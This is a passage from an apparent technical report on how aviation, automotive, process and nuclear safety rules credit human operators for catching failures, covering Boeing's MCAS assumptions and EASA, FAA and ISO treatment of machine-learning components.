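Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have, then watched how the pilots responded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and tell that the nose was dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it was evaluating the response to unintended MCAS operation regardless of the cause.

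A false angle-of-attack reading activates MCAS and also sets off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing simulated the stabilizer movement but not the faulty sensor, so its test pilots had one problem with clear symptoms. The airline crews had several problems at once and had to work out which to deal with first. Boeing lowered the hazard class because it counted on a pilot response that it had never tested under the conditions the failure creates.

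The House Committee found that at a meeting in June 2016, Boeing's engineers considered the case of a sensor wrongly reporting a high angle of attack. They decided against a redesign, partly because the stick shaker and other systems would also react and MCAS was small in comparison. They also judged repeated MCAS activation to be no worse than a single activation, but the Lion Air crew dealt with more than 20.

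It is less clear how much of MCAS's final authority the pilots experienced in the tests. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assessed a runaway to maximum authority, and that a second simulator evaluation after the 2016 redesign had not changed the hazard class. According to AirlineRatings, Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing also found in a review after the first crash that its hazard assessment still described the earlier, weaker version of MCAS.

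The rules for automatic monitors already require that the dangerous failure not also disable the monitor. Boeing was using the pilots much like a monitor, and one of its officials told a pilots' union after the first crash that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". The faulty sensor both activated MCAS and made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening, so they were not independent of the failure they were expected to catch.

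### The crew that recovered

Some evidence for Boeing's assumption comes from the same aircraft's flight on the day before the first crash. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report, describes how a different Lion Air crew flew it from Denpasar to Jakarta. The left sensor was wrong by the same 20 degrees, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After several MCAS activations, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

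This shows that the procedure could work and that pilots with ordinary training could carry it out without knowing MCAS existed. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators also named poor pilot training as a contributing factor. A better-prepared crew might well have saved flight 610.

The rating required the procedure to work reliably. A major condition may occur about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. If unintended activation had occurred as often as its major rating allowed, and every failed response had led to a crash, crews could have failed only about once in 10,000 times without exceeding the limit for catastrophic conditions. One of the three crews recovered, but it did not respond within four seconds. Three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and investigators looked at them because two had ended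 in crashes. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of one in 10,000, or with an analysis that treats the response as certain.

Blaming the accident pilots would not justify the assumption either. The NTSB noted that people fail to take the right action for many reasons and that designers should limit the consequences. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged its assumptions about response times were wrong.

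### What changed afterwards

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first two would require Boeing, and then all manufacturers of large US-certified airliners, to recheck any safety assessment that relied on pilots to respond immediately to uncommanded flight control movements. The new assessments would have to consider every alert that might accompany the failure. A third asked the FAA to pass this on to foreign regulators. Two others called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for rules that make manufacturers use them. The last two concerned cockpit tools that would show pilots which problem to deal with first. The NTSB cited a 2002 FAA and industry study that found no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, but it thought better methods had probably become available since.

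Congress concentrated on what manufacturers tell the regulator. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to give the FAA safety-critical information about new and amended designs. The FAA set out an interim policy on this duty in *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023). Manufacturers must disclose:

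- how any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew works, and how it can fail;
- any failure that they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any handling problem that meets the rules only with the help of added software.

MCAS would have fallen under the first and probably the third, and the ten-second result under the second. Manufacturers must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter an earlier submission. The FAA interprets this to include anything that could undermine a certification assumption about human factors, which would probably have covered the 2016 redesign.

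The interim policy expired in November 2024, but the disclosure duty did not, because it comes from the Act. The main change in guidance on pilot response is the FAA's 2024 circular, which added steps for verifying crew responses but still lets analysts treat a qualifying response as certain.

Disclosure would have helped the FAA see the ten-second result, but the agency had already accepted Boeing's basic premise. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the House Committee that what the agency learned after the first crash about the single sensor and the redesign had not raised serious red flags for him, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene. An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the office's unfinished draft found Boeing had complied with the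 requirements but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty.

A better test would put airline pilots who did not know what was coming in a simulator, start with the faulty sensor, and let the simulator produce all the resulting warnings and MCAS activations. That would probably have exposed the problem with MCAS, but it could not have shown that crews fail only once in 10,000 times. Even if 30 crews all responded correctly, the true miss rate could still be almost one in ten. Manufacturers can rely less on a low miss rate by making a slow response survivable, as Boeing had done on the tanker by limiting how far and how often MCAS could move the stabiliser.

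## How aviation authorities rate learned components

Aviation authorities rate a function by the severity of its failures, whether or not it contains a learned component. They are more cautious about which ratings they will approve when a function contains one. European regulators have set an explicit ceiling, and American regulators are starting with functions whose failures do little harm. A developer whose function is rated too high for approval therefore has a strong reason to argue that pilots would catch the component's mistakes.

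### The European ceiling

EASA set its ceiling in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is not binding, but it gives manufacturers early notice of what EASA is likely to expect. EASA can also apply its contents to a single project through a certification review item, a document that sets out how an applicant will handle an unusual design.

EASA will initially accept components trained by supervised learning only if the learned part contains no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples come without right answers, it will accept only level D. EASA says it set these limits because it has little experience of learned components in service and does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of its own objectives at the highest levels. One of the harder objectives is a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse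 a network may perform on new inputs than on the data its developers used.

A second limit is that EASA does not want developers to reduce the assurance level of any item inside an AI/ML constituent, its term for the learned part of a system. A constituent contains the item that runs the network and the conventional items that prepare its inputs and process its outputs.

For a hazardous failure, the usual aerospace guidelines let a developer build two independent items to level C instead of one to level B. Under the second limit, a developer cannot use this option to get under the ceiling by putting two dissimilar networks in one constituent and rating each level C.

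EASA's limit is less clear when the other safeguard is outside the constituent, such as a conventional program that checks the network's output. The limit could forbid only trade-offs between items inside the constituent, or it could mean that a learned item keeps the level of the function it serves, whatever surrounds it. Bezzecchi and colleagues lean towards the second reading, since they say that developers may not assume a lower criticality for a learned element because it belongs to a larger system. An applicant who plans to rely on an external monitor would need to settle this with EASA early. The agency says it will revisit the limit once it has more experience.

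Neither limit mentions pilots, so engineers can still count a qualifying crew action in the functional hazard assessment. EASA says the same safety assessment principles apply to learned components, although they need additional guidance. A credible pilot response can therefore lower a function to level C before the ceiling applies.

A hypothetical network estimates how much runway an aircraft needs to stop and shows the figure to the pilots. If pilots would believe a figure that was far too short, the failure might be rated hazardous, and EASA would not accept the network. If the developer can show that pilots always compare the figure with the landing tables and have time to choose another runway, the failure might be rated major, and the network becomes eligible. The difference between levels B and C mostly affects cost for conventional software, but here it determines whether the product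 can enter service. A reviewer should therefore look especially hard at a rating that falls just within EASA's limit because the crew is expected to catch errors.

### Why "the pilot decides" is not a rating

EASA also sorts learned systems by AI Level, which describes how authority is divided between the system and the person. The first version of the scheme had three levels. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, includes a Level 0.

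| AI Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A and 2B | Selects and carries out some actions | Oversees the system and can override it at any time |
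| 3A | Decides and acts | Safeguards it from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no role |

A Level 1 system can be high-risk even though a person makes all the decisions, because the AI Level and the criticality rating measure different things. For example, a network that estimates an aircraft's attitude from a camera and draws the result on both pilots' main displays belongs in Level 1A because it only provides information. But misleading attitude on both displays is catastrophic, so the function would need criticality level A, far above EASA's ceiling.

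A system can also have high autonomy and low criticality. One that adjusts the cabin lighting without any human involvement would be Level 3B, but its failure might have no safety effect. EASA uses both scales to decide which of its objectives an applicant has to meet.

A pilot can make a decision without checking the information behind it. For example, a pilot who banks the aircraft to match a false horizon is exercising full authority but has not noticed the error. A developer who wants credit for the pilot's monitoring therefore has to show that the pilot has some way to discover such errors, because the AI Level does not establish this.

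EASA now makes a similar point in its conference paper, which says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough and that people may trust a system too much or too little. EASA wants people to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of override and recovery. It suggests that regulators ask applicants, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS would have been poor evidence on that question, because they left out the alerts that accompany a failed sensor.

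According to the same paper, a tool that an approved organisation uses in its work may not need qualification, the formal process for showing that a tool is dependable, if someone or something fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. These provisions cover organisations' tools, not equipment that pilots use in flight.

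A maintenance company might use a network to look for cracks in photographs of engine parts. If an inspector examines every photograph without seeing the network's result, the inspector can still catch a crack that the network misses. If the inspector looks only at the photographs the network flags, the company relies on the network alone for the rest. Most cockpit cross-checks are closer to the second arrangement, because pilots look at only some values some of the time, often after seeing the system's answer.

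### European rules still in draft

EASA has begun turning the concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it published a draft for comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the draft covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, and is meant to encourage controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In its September 2026 conference paper, it still described the specifications in the first as proposed.

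In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from an explicit store of knowledge).

The proposed issue could give developers another way to a lower rating, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the issue's opening chapters. If a developer shows a "net safety benefit", meaning that a learned system makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce the required assurance level by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The post is a secondary account of a draft, so the details may change.

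The idea differs significantly from current practice, which ignores any harm the system prevents. For instance, a network that warns pilots about nearby aircraft might occasionally distract them with a false alarm but prevent several collisions for each accident it contributes to. The proposal would let the developer count those prevented collisions as well as the false alarms and missed aircraft.

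Showing a net safety benefit would not require proof that pilots catch each of the network's errors, but the measured benefit would shrink if pilots ignored good warnings or followed bad ones. That seems a better way to account for pilots than assuming they always respond correctly, provided the developer can measure rare accidents well enough. Few developers will have a long enough service record for that when they first apply.

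The blog post also describes a form of Level 3 oversight in which an independent system replaces the human supervisor. Such a system would be much closer to an automatic monitor than to a pilot.

### An industry standard that has slipped

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details of assurance, as they do with DO-178C for software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, has been working on a standard for machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

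The draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324 is not yet available to applicants. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the committee told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that it hoped to publish in June 2026. It had received about 1,800 comments in a first SAE ballot and planned a second. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development, and EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

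The first edition of the standard will cover supervised learning in which the parameters stay fixed after deployment, up to level C. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. EASA has the same limit for aircraft. For air traffic control software, which is rated from SWAL 1 (strictest) to SWAL 4, the draft standard extends to SWAL 2, while EASA's 2024 paper rules out both SWAL 1 and SWAL 2. A developer could therefore follow the standard for SWAL 2 software that EASA would not initially accept.

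SAE International and EUROCAE have also left human factors out of the first edition. The committee has a separate group on the subject, and EUROCAE lists a report on it with the same target date, the end of 2026. A function may be eligible for the standard only because its developer assumed that pilots would catch errors. The standard will cover how well the network performs but will not help test that assumption, so the developer will have to find evidence about the crew elsewhere.

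According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. The FAA was also concerned that the standard puts too much weight on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the finished network.

### The American approach

The FAA set out its approach in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which does not contain detailed certification rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA wants to use existing certification processes wherever they work and to learn from real projects before writing general rules. It plans to start with narrow functions of low criticality, such as level D advisory tools, and to move to more critical ones as it gains confidence. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and will deal with learned systems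 first.

Two of its principles affect how much human monitoring can count toward a lower rating. One is to avoid treating AI as a person, which keeps responsibility with the people who design and develop the system. A manufacturer can therefore hardly argue that its network is a junior crew member whom the captain supervises. The other is to use operations where the FAA accepts more risk, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Developers can use these operations to collect evidence about errors, and about whether people notice them, before the network flies with passengers.

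In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained network that it expects applicants to write requirements for and then demonstrate. For an altitude adviser, they would mean roughly the following:

- **Precision:** how closely the network's suggestions match the altitudes in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what it suggests inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside it.
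- **Expected error:** how far off its suggestions are likely to be in use.
- **Level of confidence:** how sure the developer can be, statistically, of the network's results.
- **Sensitivity:** whether a small change in an input, such as one degree of temperature, moves the suggestion by thousands of feet.
- **Data completeness:** whether the examples cover the full range of weights, speeds, temperatures and winds.

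Engineers can use the six metrics to see what the pilot would have to deal with, though none of them measures the pilot. If small errors are harmless, a network that makes many of them but no large ones leaves the pilot an easy job. A very sensitive network might make a large error in conditions that seem ordinary, when the pilot would have no reason to expect it.

The US Air Force certifies its own aircraft, so civil rules do not determine how it treats learned components. Its 2022 advisory AA-22-02, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, covers neural networks and similar software in functions where a failure could be dangerous. The Air Force warns that such software typically does not meet all of its verification expectations for safety-critical software. It advises aircraft programme offices that they may need special system architectures and a tailored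 set of standards and methods of compliance, and recommends that they consult its experts early in development. The advisory does not limit how critical a function using such software can be.

The advisory is only about two pages long, and its remedies are all technical. It does not discuss human monitoring, either as a reason for a lower rating or as a way to make up for missing evidence. A programme office that wanted to rely on a pilot to monitor the system would have to justify this under the Air Force's general airworthiness criteria.

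### Recommended Cruise Level

Three examples show how much a rating can depend on a human check. For each, it helps to imagine a crew that accepts all of the system's output. If the result is still harmless, the rating depends on the worst outcome being mild, but if the result is an accident, any lower rating has to depend on the crew's ability to notice the system's errors.

Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser is the easiest to defend. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-criticality trial, which let them concentrate on the new kinds of evidence that a neural network needs. They used an FAA issue paper, a procedure in which the agency and an applicant agree on how to show compliance when existing guidance does not cover a design.

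Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company described the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain. It also explained where the training data came from, how it selected them, and which tools and settings it used in training. Its test results showed that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA approved the resulting method of compliance, which applies to several of its technical standard orders, the minimum standards it sets for types of aircraft equipment.

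The FAA did not reduce the assurance requirements for the neural network because it was only a sub-component of a larger piece of software. Collins had to supply everything a level D function normally requires, in a form that suited a neural network.

All the evidence on the list concerns the network. If Collins had argued that bad suggestions were dangerous but that pilots would reject them, the list would probably include simulator trials with pilots. It includes none, which suggests that the "pilot in the loop" part of the justification mattered less than the wording implies.

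If a crew accepted every suggestion, ordinary errors would only waste fuel. If the network suggested an altitude far above what the aircraft can manage, the crew would still have to ask air traffic control for permission, then climb for several minutes while watching its speed margin shrink. Most crews would stop well before they were in danger. Safety therefore depends mostly on ordinary errors being mild, and a fairly undemanding human check covers the rest.

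Advisory status alone poorly explains the rating, because a false attitude display is also advisory in the sense that pilots are free to disregard it. The altitude adviser differs in that pilots lose almost nothing by ignoring it and not much by following it.

### Runway alignment

In their analysis of a runway system for the FAA, Paul and colleagues assumed for research purposes that it had the highest criticality rating, level A, both with a supervisor who can override the autopilot (corresponding to EASA's Level 2) and without one (Level 3B).

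When the team chose among four possible systems, it gave the highest weight to criteria such as whether a system would suit both levels of autonomy, and the lowest non-zero weight to how safety-critical the system was. The team's method asked engineers to consider whether a failure would be apparent and what the crew could do about it, but the only reason given for the catastrophic ratings was that the aircraft could lose the ability to land safely.

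A rough calculation shows why an override might not change that. Suppose an airliner touches down at 70 metres per second on the centre line of a runway 45 metres wide, and a wrong heading makes the autopilot steer three degrees off that line. The aircraft moves sideways at about 3.7 metres per second. Its outer wheels, about 4 metres from its centre, start a little over 18 metres from the runway edge and cross it after about five seconds. If the supervisor needs four seconds to recognise the problem and respond, as Boeing assumed for a runaway stabiliser, about one second remains to turn the aircraft back.

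These figures are invented, and a smaller error would leave more time. But the supervisor would also have to notice a drift of a few metres while the aircraft was braking and some steering movement was expected. Neither the mildness of the outcome nor the human check can lower this rating much. An engineer who wanted a lower rating would have to change the design, for example by limiting how sharply the system can steer.

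The system has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management computer combines their outputs and must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would help a supervisor only when the networks disagree. Although its training images covered all conditions, the network that Paul and colleagues considered had an error score of 15.7 at night and below 4 at other times. If the three networks are identical, darkness could mislead them all at once, and they might agree closely enough to prevent the alert.

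A level A learned component is above EASA's ceiling and outside the draft industry standard. The team therefore used Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. Developers must show that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the product does what the specification requires, and that nothing else in the product has an unacceptable effect.

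The third is the difficult one for a neural network. Paul and colleagues accept that a network may someday give a wrong answer to an ordinary input that was missing from its training data, and that requirements on the network cannot rule this out. They therefore require something downstream to catch the error. They assign this task to the flight management computer, for which engineers can write requirements and run tests, rather than to the supervising pilot.

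### Visual landing guidance

A human check could matter most in the third example, a proposed neural network that would guide an aircraft to a runway from camera images. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, trace the example to a ten-month project that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of autonomous flight software, finished in March 2020. The project examined how evidence about the network's performance, together with filtering and monitoring during flight, could contribute to a safety assessment.

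EASA later used the example in its first guidance for Level 1 systems, where the pilot makes the decisions and carries out the actions. EASA's 2024 concept paper also includes it in an annex of examples meant to test whether the objectives are workable, but inclusion there does not mean approval.

A crew that accepted all of this system's guidance could land short of the runway or beside it. To stay within EASA's limit, a developer would have to show that misleading guidance is a failure condition no worse than "major", and the obvious argument is that the pilot can see the runway.

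In clear daylight, pilot monitoring is a good argument for a lower rating. The pilot can see the runway without relying on the camera or the network. Guidance that points at a field will look wrong well before the aircraft gets there, and every pilot practises abandoning an approach. The check meets most of the conditions for credit without requiring any special skill.

Pilot monitoring is a weaker safeguard in the conditions where pilots would most like help. Low sun, haze, snow and darkness make a runway harder for both a camera and a person to recognise, and cloud hides it from both. If the aircraft comes out of cloud at 200 feet while descending at 700 feet per minute, the pilot has about 17 seconds before touchdown to find the runway, compare it with the guidance and decide whether to continue. Some errors would also look plausible. For example, a network that picked the wrong one of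 two parallel runways would guide the crew to a real runway, properly lit and marked.

Pilots can check the guidance best when they hardly need it, so the safety case weakens as the system becomes more useful. A developer who wants level C because the pilot can see the runway should therefore make that visibility an operating limit, and require crews to stop using the guidance when they cannot see well enough to check it.

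## Cars, process plants and nuclear stations: putting a figure on the human response

Aviation engineers either treat a pilot's response as certain or leave it out of the analysis. Carmakers and chemical companies estimate how often people respond successfully, and that estimate can lower the rating directly. The US nuclear regulator mainly compares how long operators have to respond with how long they need.

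### How ISO 26262 counts the driver

Carmakers rate electronic systems under ISO 26262, an international standard for safety when something malfunctions. The rating is the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from D (strictest) to A. A system below A needs only ordinary quality management. Engineers find the level through a hazard analysis, the subject of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the third part of the standard. They picture each malfunction in a particular driving situation and grade three things:

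- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, which is how often cars are in that situation;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, which is how likely the driver or someone else on the road is to avoid the harm.

Engineers can then add up the three numbers, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL. Engineers assume an average driver who has ordinary training and is fit to drive.

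An annex to the standard links each controllability class to a share of drivers. The table's last column shows the rating when severity and exposure are both at their highest.

| Class | Description | Drivers able to avoid the harm | ASIL with S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
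| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% | D |

Suppose a lane-keeping assistant wrongly steers a car towards oncoming traffic on a country road. A head-on collision could kill (S3), and cars spend much of their time on such roads (E4). If the steering motor is strong enough to surprise most drivers and overpower some of them, the failure is C3 and the function needs ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some self-steering failures as typical examples of that level. If engineers limit the motor's force so that at least nine drivers in ten can hold the wheel straight, the failure is C2 and the level drops to ASIL C, even though the road and traffic are the same. If 99 drivers in 100 can resist the motor, the level drops to ASIL B.

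Under ISO 26262, moving from C2 to C1 cuts the largest permitted share of drivers who fail to avoid harm from one in ten to one in a hundred, and lowers the rating by one letter. Unlike in aviation, a more reliable human response therefore lowers the rating even if a failed response is as harmful as before.

Engineers often have to choose the controllability class by judgement, and a difference of one class changes the function's rating by one ASIL. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that different people rate the same situation differently, and that one person may rate it differently on another day. It recommends erring on the pessimistic side.

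### What twenty drivers can prove

A developer can also test drivers. The usual method comes from a code of practice for driver assistance systems, developed by three European research projects called RESPONSE that ran from 1998 to 2008. The *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), from EUCAR, the European carmakers' research association, describes this history and provides a successor for more automated cars.

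Under the older code, developers test whether ordinary drivers can cope with an unexpected fault by triggering it while they drive a car. If 20 drivers produce valid results and all keep control, developers can rate the failure C2.

If a share *p* of all drivers would cope, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all cope is *pⁿ*, which is about 4% for *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 20. If all 20 drivers in a trial cope, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers would, which is short of the 90% in the annex. Showing 90% at the same confidence takes 29 drivers without a failure, or 46 with one failure. Showing the 99% for C1 takes 299 drivers without a failure, and few developers will run a trial that large for each malfunction. C1 ratings therefore usually have to rest on argument, comparison with similar systems, or measurements such as steering force.

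A system that exactly 90% of drivers can control has only a 12% chance of passing the test, which requires 20 successes out of 20, so one that passes at the first attempt is probably better than that. A pass is much weaker evidence if the developer repeats the test with new drivers until one group succeeds, because the same system has a 48% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A reviewer should therefore ask about earlier trials and any results the developer discarded as invalid.

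The calculation accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people who will buy the car, and that their state during a short drive with an observer resembles their state on the way home from work. If everyone in the trial was unusually alert, a larger sample would not correct the resulting bias.

### The driver who is not driving

Controllability dates from when the driver was always steering and therefore always aware of the road. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the definitions assume an attentive driver. That assumption is fair for somebody holding the wheel, but much less reliable for somebody supervising a car that steers itself.

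Engineers divide driving automation into levels, which are different from EASA's AI Levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors the road and remains responsible for reacting. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, and a person must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the car needs no human fallback.

The credit for human control mostly disappears from Level 3 upwards. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general, because the person in the car may have a disability or no driving licence. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) finds that the higher ratings spread to older parts of the car, so brakes designed for a car with an attentive driver may need a new analysis once an automated system relies on them. *Re-imagining ISO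 26262* proposes assessing the ability to avoid harm by how well the system can fall back to a safe condition and how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do, rather than by what the driver can do.

Level 2 is harder because the driver is expected to react. A developer could class the lane-keeping failure as C2 after a trial with 20 people who had their hands on the wheel, then carry the class over to a hands-free version. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side, so if it drifts sideways at one metre per second, it crosses the line in less than a second. A driver with both hands on the wheel feels the tug at once, but a driver whose hands are in their lap has to see the drift, reach for the wheel and steer back. Experiments and crashes with supervised driving give reason to doubt that this reliably happens in time. The rating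 should come from a new trial with the hands-free system, after the drivers have used it for long enough to relax.

### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults. A learned component can cause an accident without a fault, for example when a camera network classifies a shadow as a lane marking and the car steers to follow it. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 leaves out such shortcomings in normal performance, but a second standard, ISO 21448, covers them and specifically includes functions that use machine learning (ISO, 2022).

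ISO 21448 is stricter about the driver's attention. It treats a sleeping or inattentive Level 2 driver as "indirect misuse", because the driver did not cause the system's error but made it less controllable. Manufacturers have to consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee, so they can't rely only on a manual that tells the driver to watch the road. Falling asleep counts as misuse whether or not a monitoring camera would catch it.

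ISO gives an example of a highway assistant with such a camera. Harm requires three things to coincide:

1. Some condition on the road makes the assistant steer along a wrong path.
2. The driver is inattentive and does not notice in time.
3. Some other condition prevents the camera from noticing that the driver is inattentive.

A developer who wants to rely on the driver has to examine what could make the camera fail. If drivers on dull night motorways are drowsy and the camera works badly in the dark, drowsiness and camera failure will tend to happen together.

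Under ISO 21448, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents over a given distance, and gathers evidence that the car meets it, rather than assigning an ASIL. One of ISO's examples compares an unwanted lane-keeping movement with a sideways gust of wind, which most drivers handle without trouble, and uses the comparison to limit how strongly the system may steer. A developer who limits steering this way needs to assume much less about drivers' attention.

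ISO published the most recent of the three documents, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. This specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles helps developers show that an AI component meets the safety requirements set by the vehicle-level analysis. Engineers decide how much to count on the driver before this step, so the specification does little to test the controllability class.

### Operators as a layer of protection

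Chemical plants and refineries rate an automatic shutdown function by how much it has to reduce risk. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, a function with safety integrity level (SIL) 1 reduces the frequency of an accident by a factor of 10 to 100, and one with SIL 2 by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Engineers often choose the level with a layers-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. If the result is higher than the frequency the company will tolerate, the shutdown function has to reduce it to that level.

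Suppose a control valve sticks about once in ten years and lets the pressure in a vessel climb. The relief valve fails one time in a hundred, so without further protection the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. The company tolerates one burst in 200,000 years. The shutdown function must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which requires SIL 2. If the engineers add a high-pressure alarm and assume that the operator fails to deal with it one time in ten, the burst frequency falls to once in 10,000 years. The shutdown function then has to reduce the risk only by a factor of 20, and SIL 1 is enough.

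If operators at this plant actually fail three times in ten, and the company builds the function to the factor of 20, the vessel will burst about once in 67,000 years, three times the tolerated frequency. The company would have few real chances to discover the operators' failure rate, because the valve sticks only once a decade.

Two guideline books from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, published in 2001 and 2015, accept a human response as one protection layer in a scenario. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) observes that neither book explains how to tell when a human layer is appropriate. That is left to the analyst, who has to judge whether a person is the best choice among the available safeguards. The usual conditions are:

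- The alarm must be separate from the fault. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a trade article, includes the sensors, valves, communication networks and input cards in this. If the stuck valve also serves as the operator's means of lowering the pressure, the alarm is useless.
- The operator must have enough time to notice the alarm, decide, walk to a valve if necessary and close it, and the process must then have time to respond.
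- A written procedure must tell the operator what to do, so that the response does not depend on diagnosis under pressure.
- The plant must train operators in the response, test them on it and keep the alarm itself in working order.

The person responding must also be independent of whatever caused the hazard. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, another trade article, notes that human error can start the scenario. An operator who opened the wrong valve may not believe the alarm that follows.

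*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as a single alarm function. If a company claims that this function reduces risk by a factor of up to ten, HSE treats it as low-integrity, though the company must still document, maintain and test it and train people to use it. If the company claims a larger reduction, the whole function becomes a safety instrumented system and must meet the standard IEC 61511. The standard allows an operator to be part of such a system, but including one makes the claim much harder to support.

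It is difficult to claim a failure rate much below one in ten for an operator's response to an alarm, because the equipment can fail too. If the alarm and the valve together fail one time in 20 and the operator also fails one time in 20, the whole response fails nearly one time in ten and qualifies only for the ordinary credit. HSE's *Control systems* gives one failure in ten demands as typical for operator action and one in a hundred as the best case.

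Companies apply the convention differently. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference abstract from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, some give alarms no credit and others allow a factor of 100. In the example above, the first policy would put the shutdown function at SIL 2 and the second would require no SIL-rated function, although the people and the alarm are the same.

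Some engineers doubt the typical figure too. In his talk *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot asked whether companies do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time. AIChE's *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* points to nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which so many alarms sound at once that an operator cannot pick out the important one. In *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, presented at a conference, Stack and Delanoy described a scoring method that the chemical company Dow developed to help its safety teams decide how much credit a particular response deserves. HSE declines to set reliability figures for particular tasks in its guidance on alarms, and warns that methods for estimating human reliability need expert users and can themselves be wrong.

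### Nuclear power: time available and time required

A reactor's protection system usually has several redundant channels. If they all run the same program, one hidden mistake can disable every channel when the reactor needs them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not think traditional analysis can predict how likely such a failure is, so its staff consider what would happen if all the channels failed, using the review criteria in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). A company that cannot rule the failure out or show that its consequences are acceptable needs another way to protect the reactor, which can be an operator using a manual switch.

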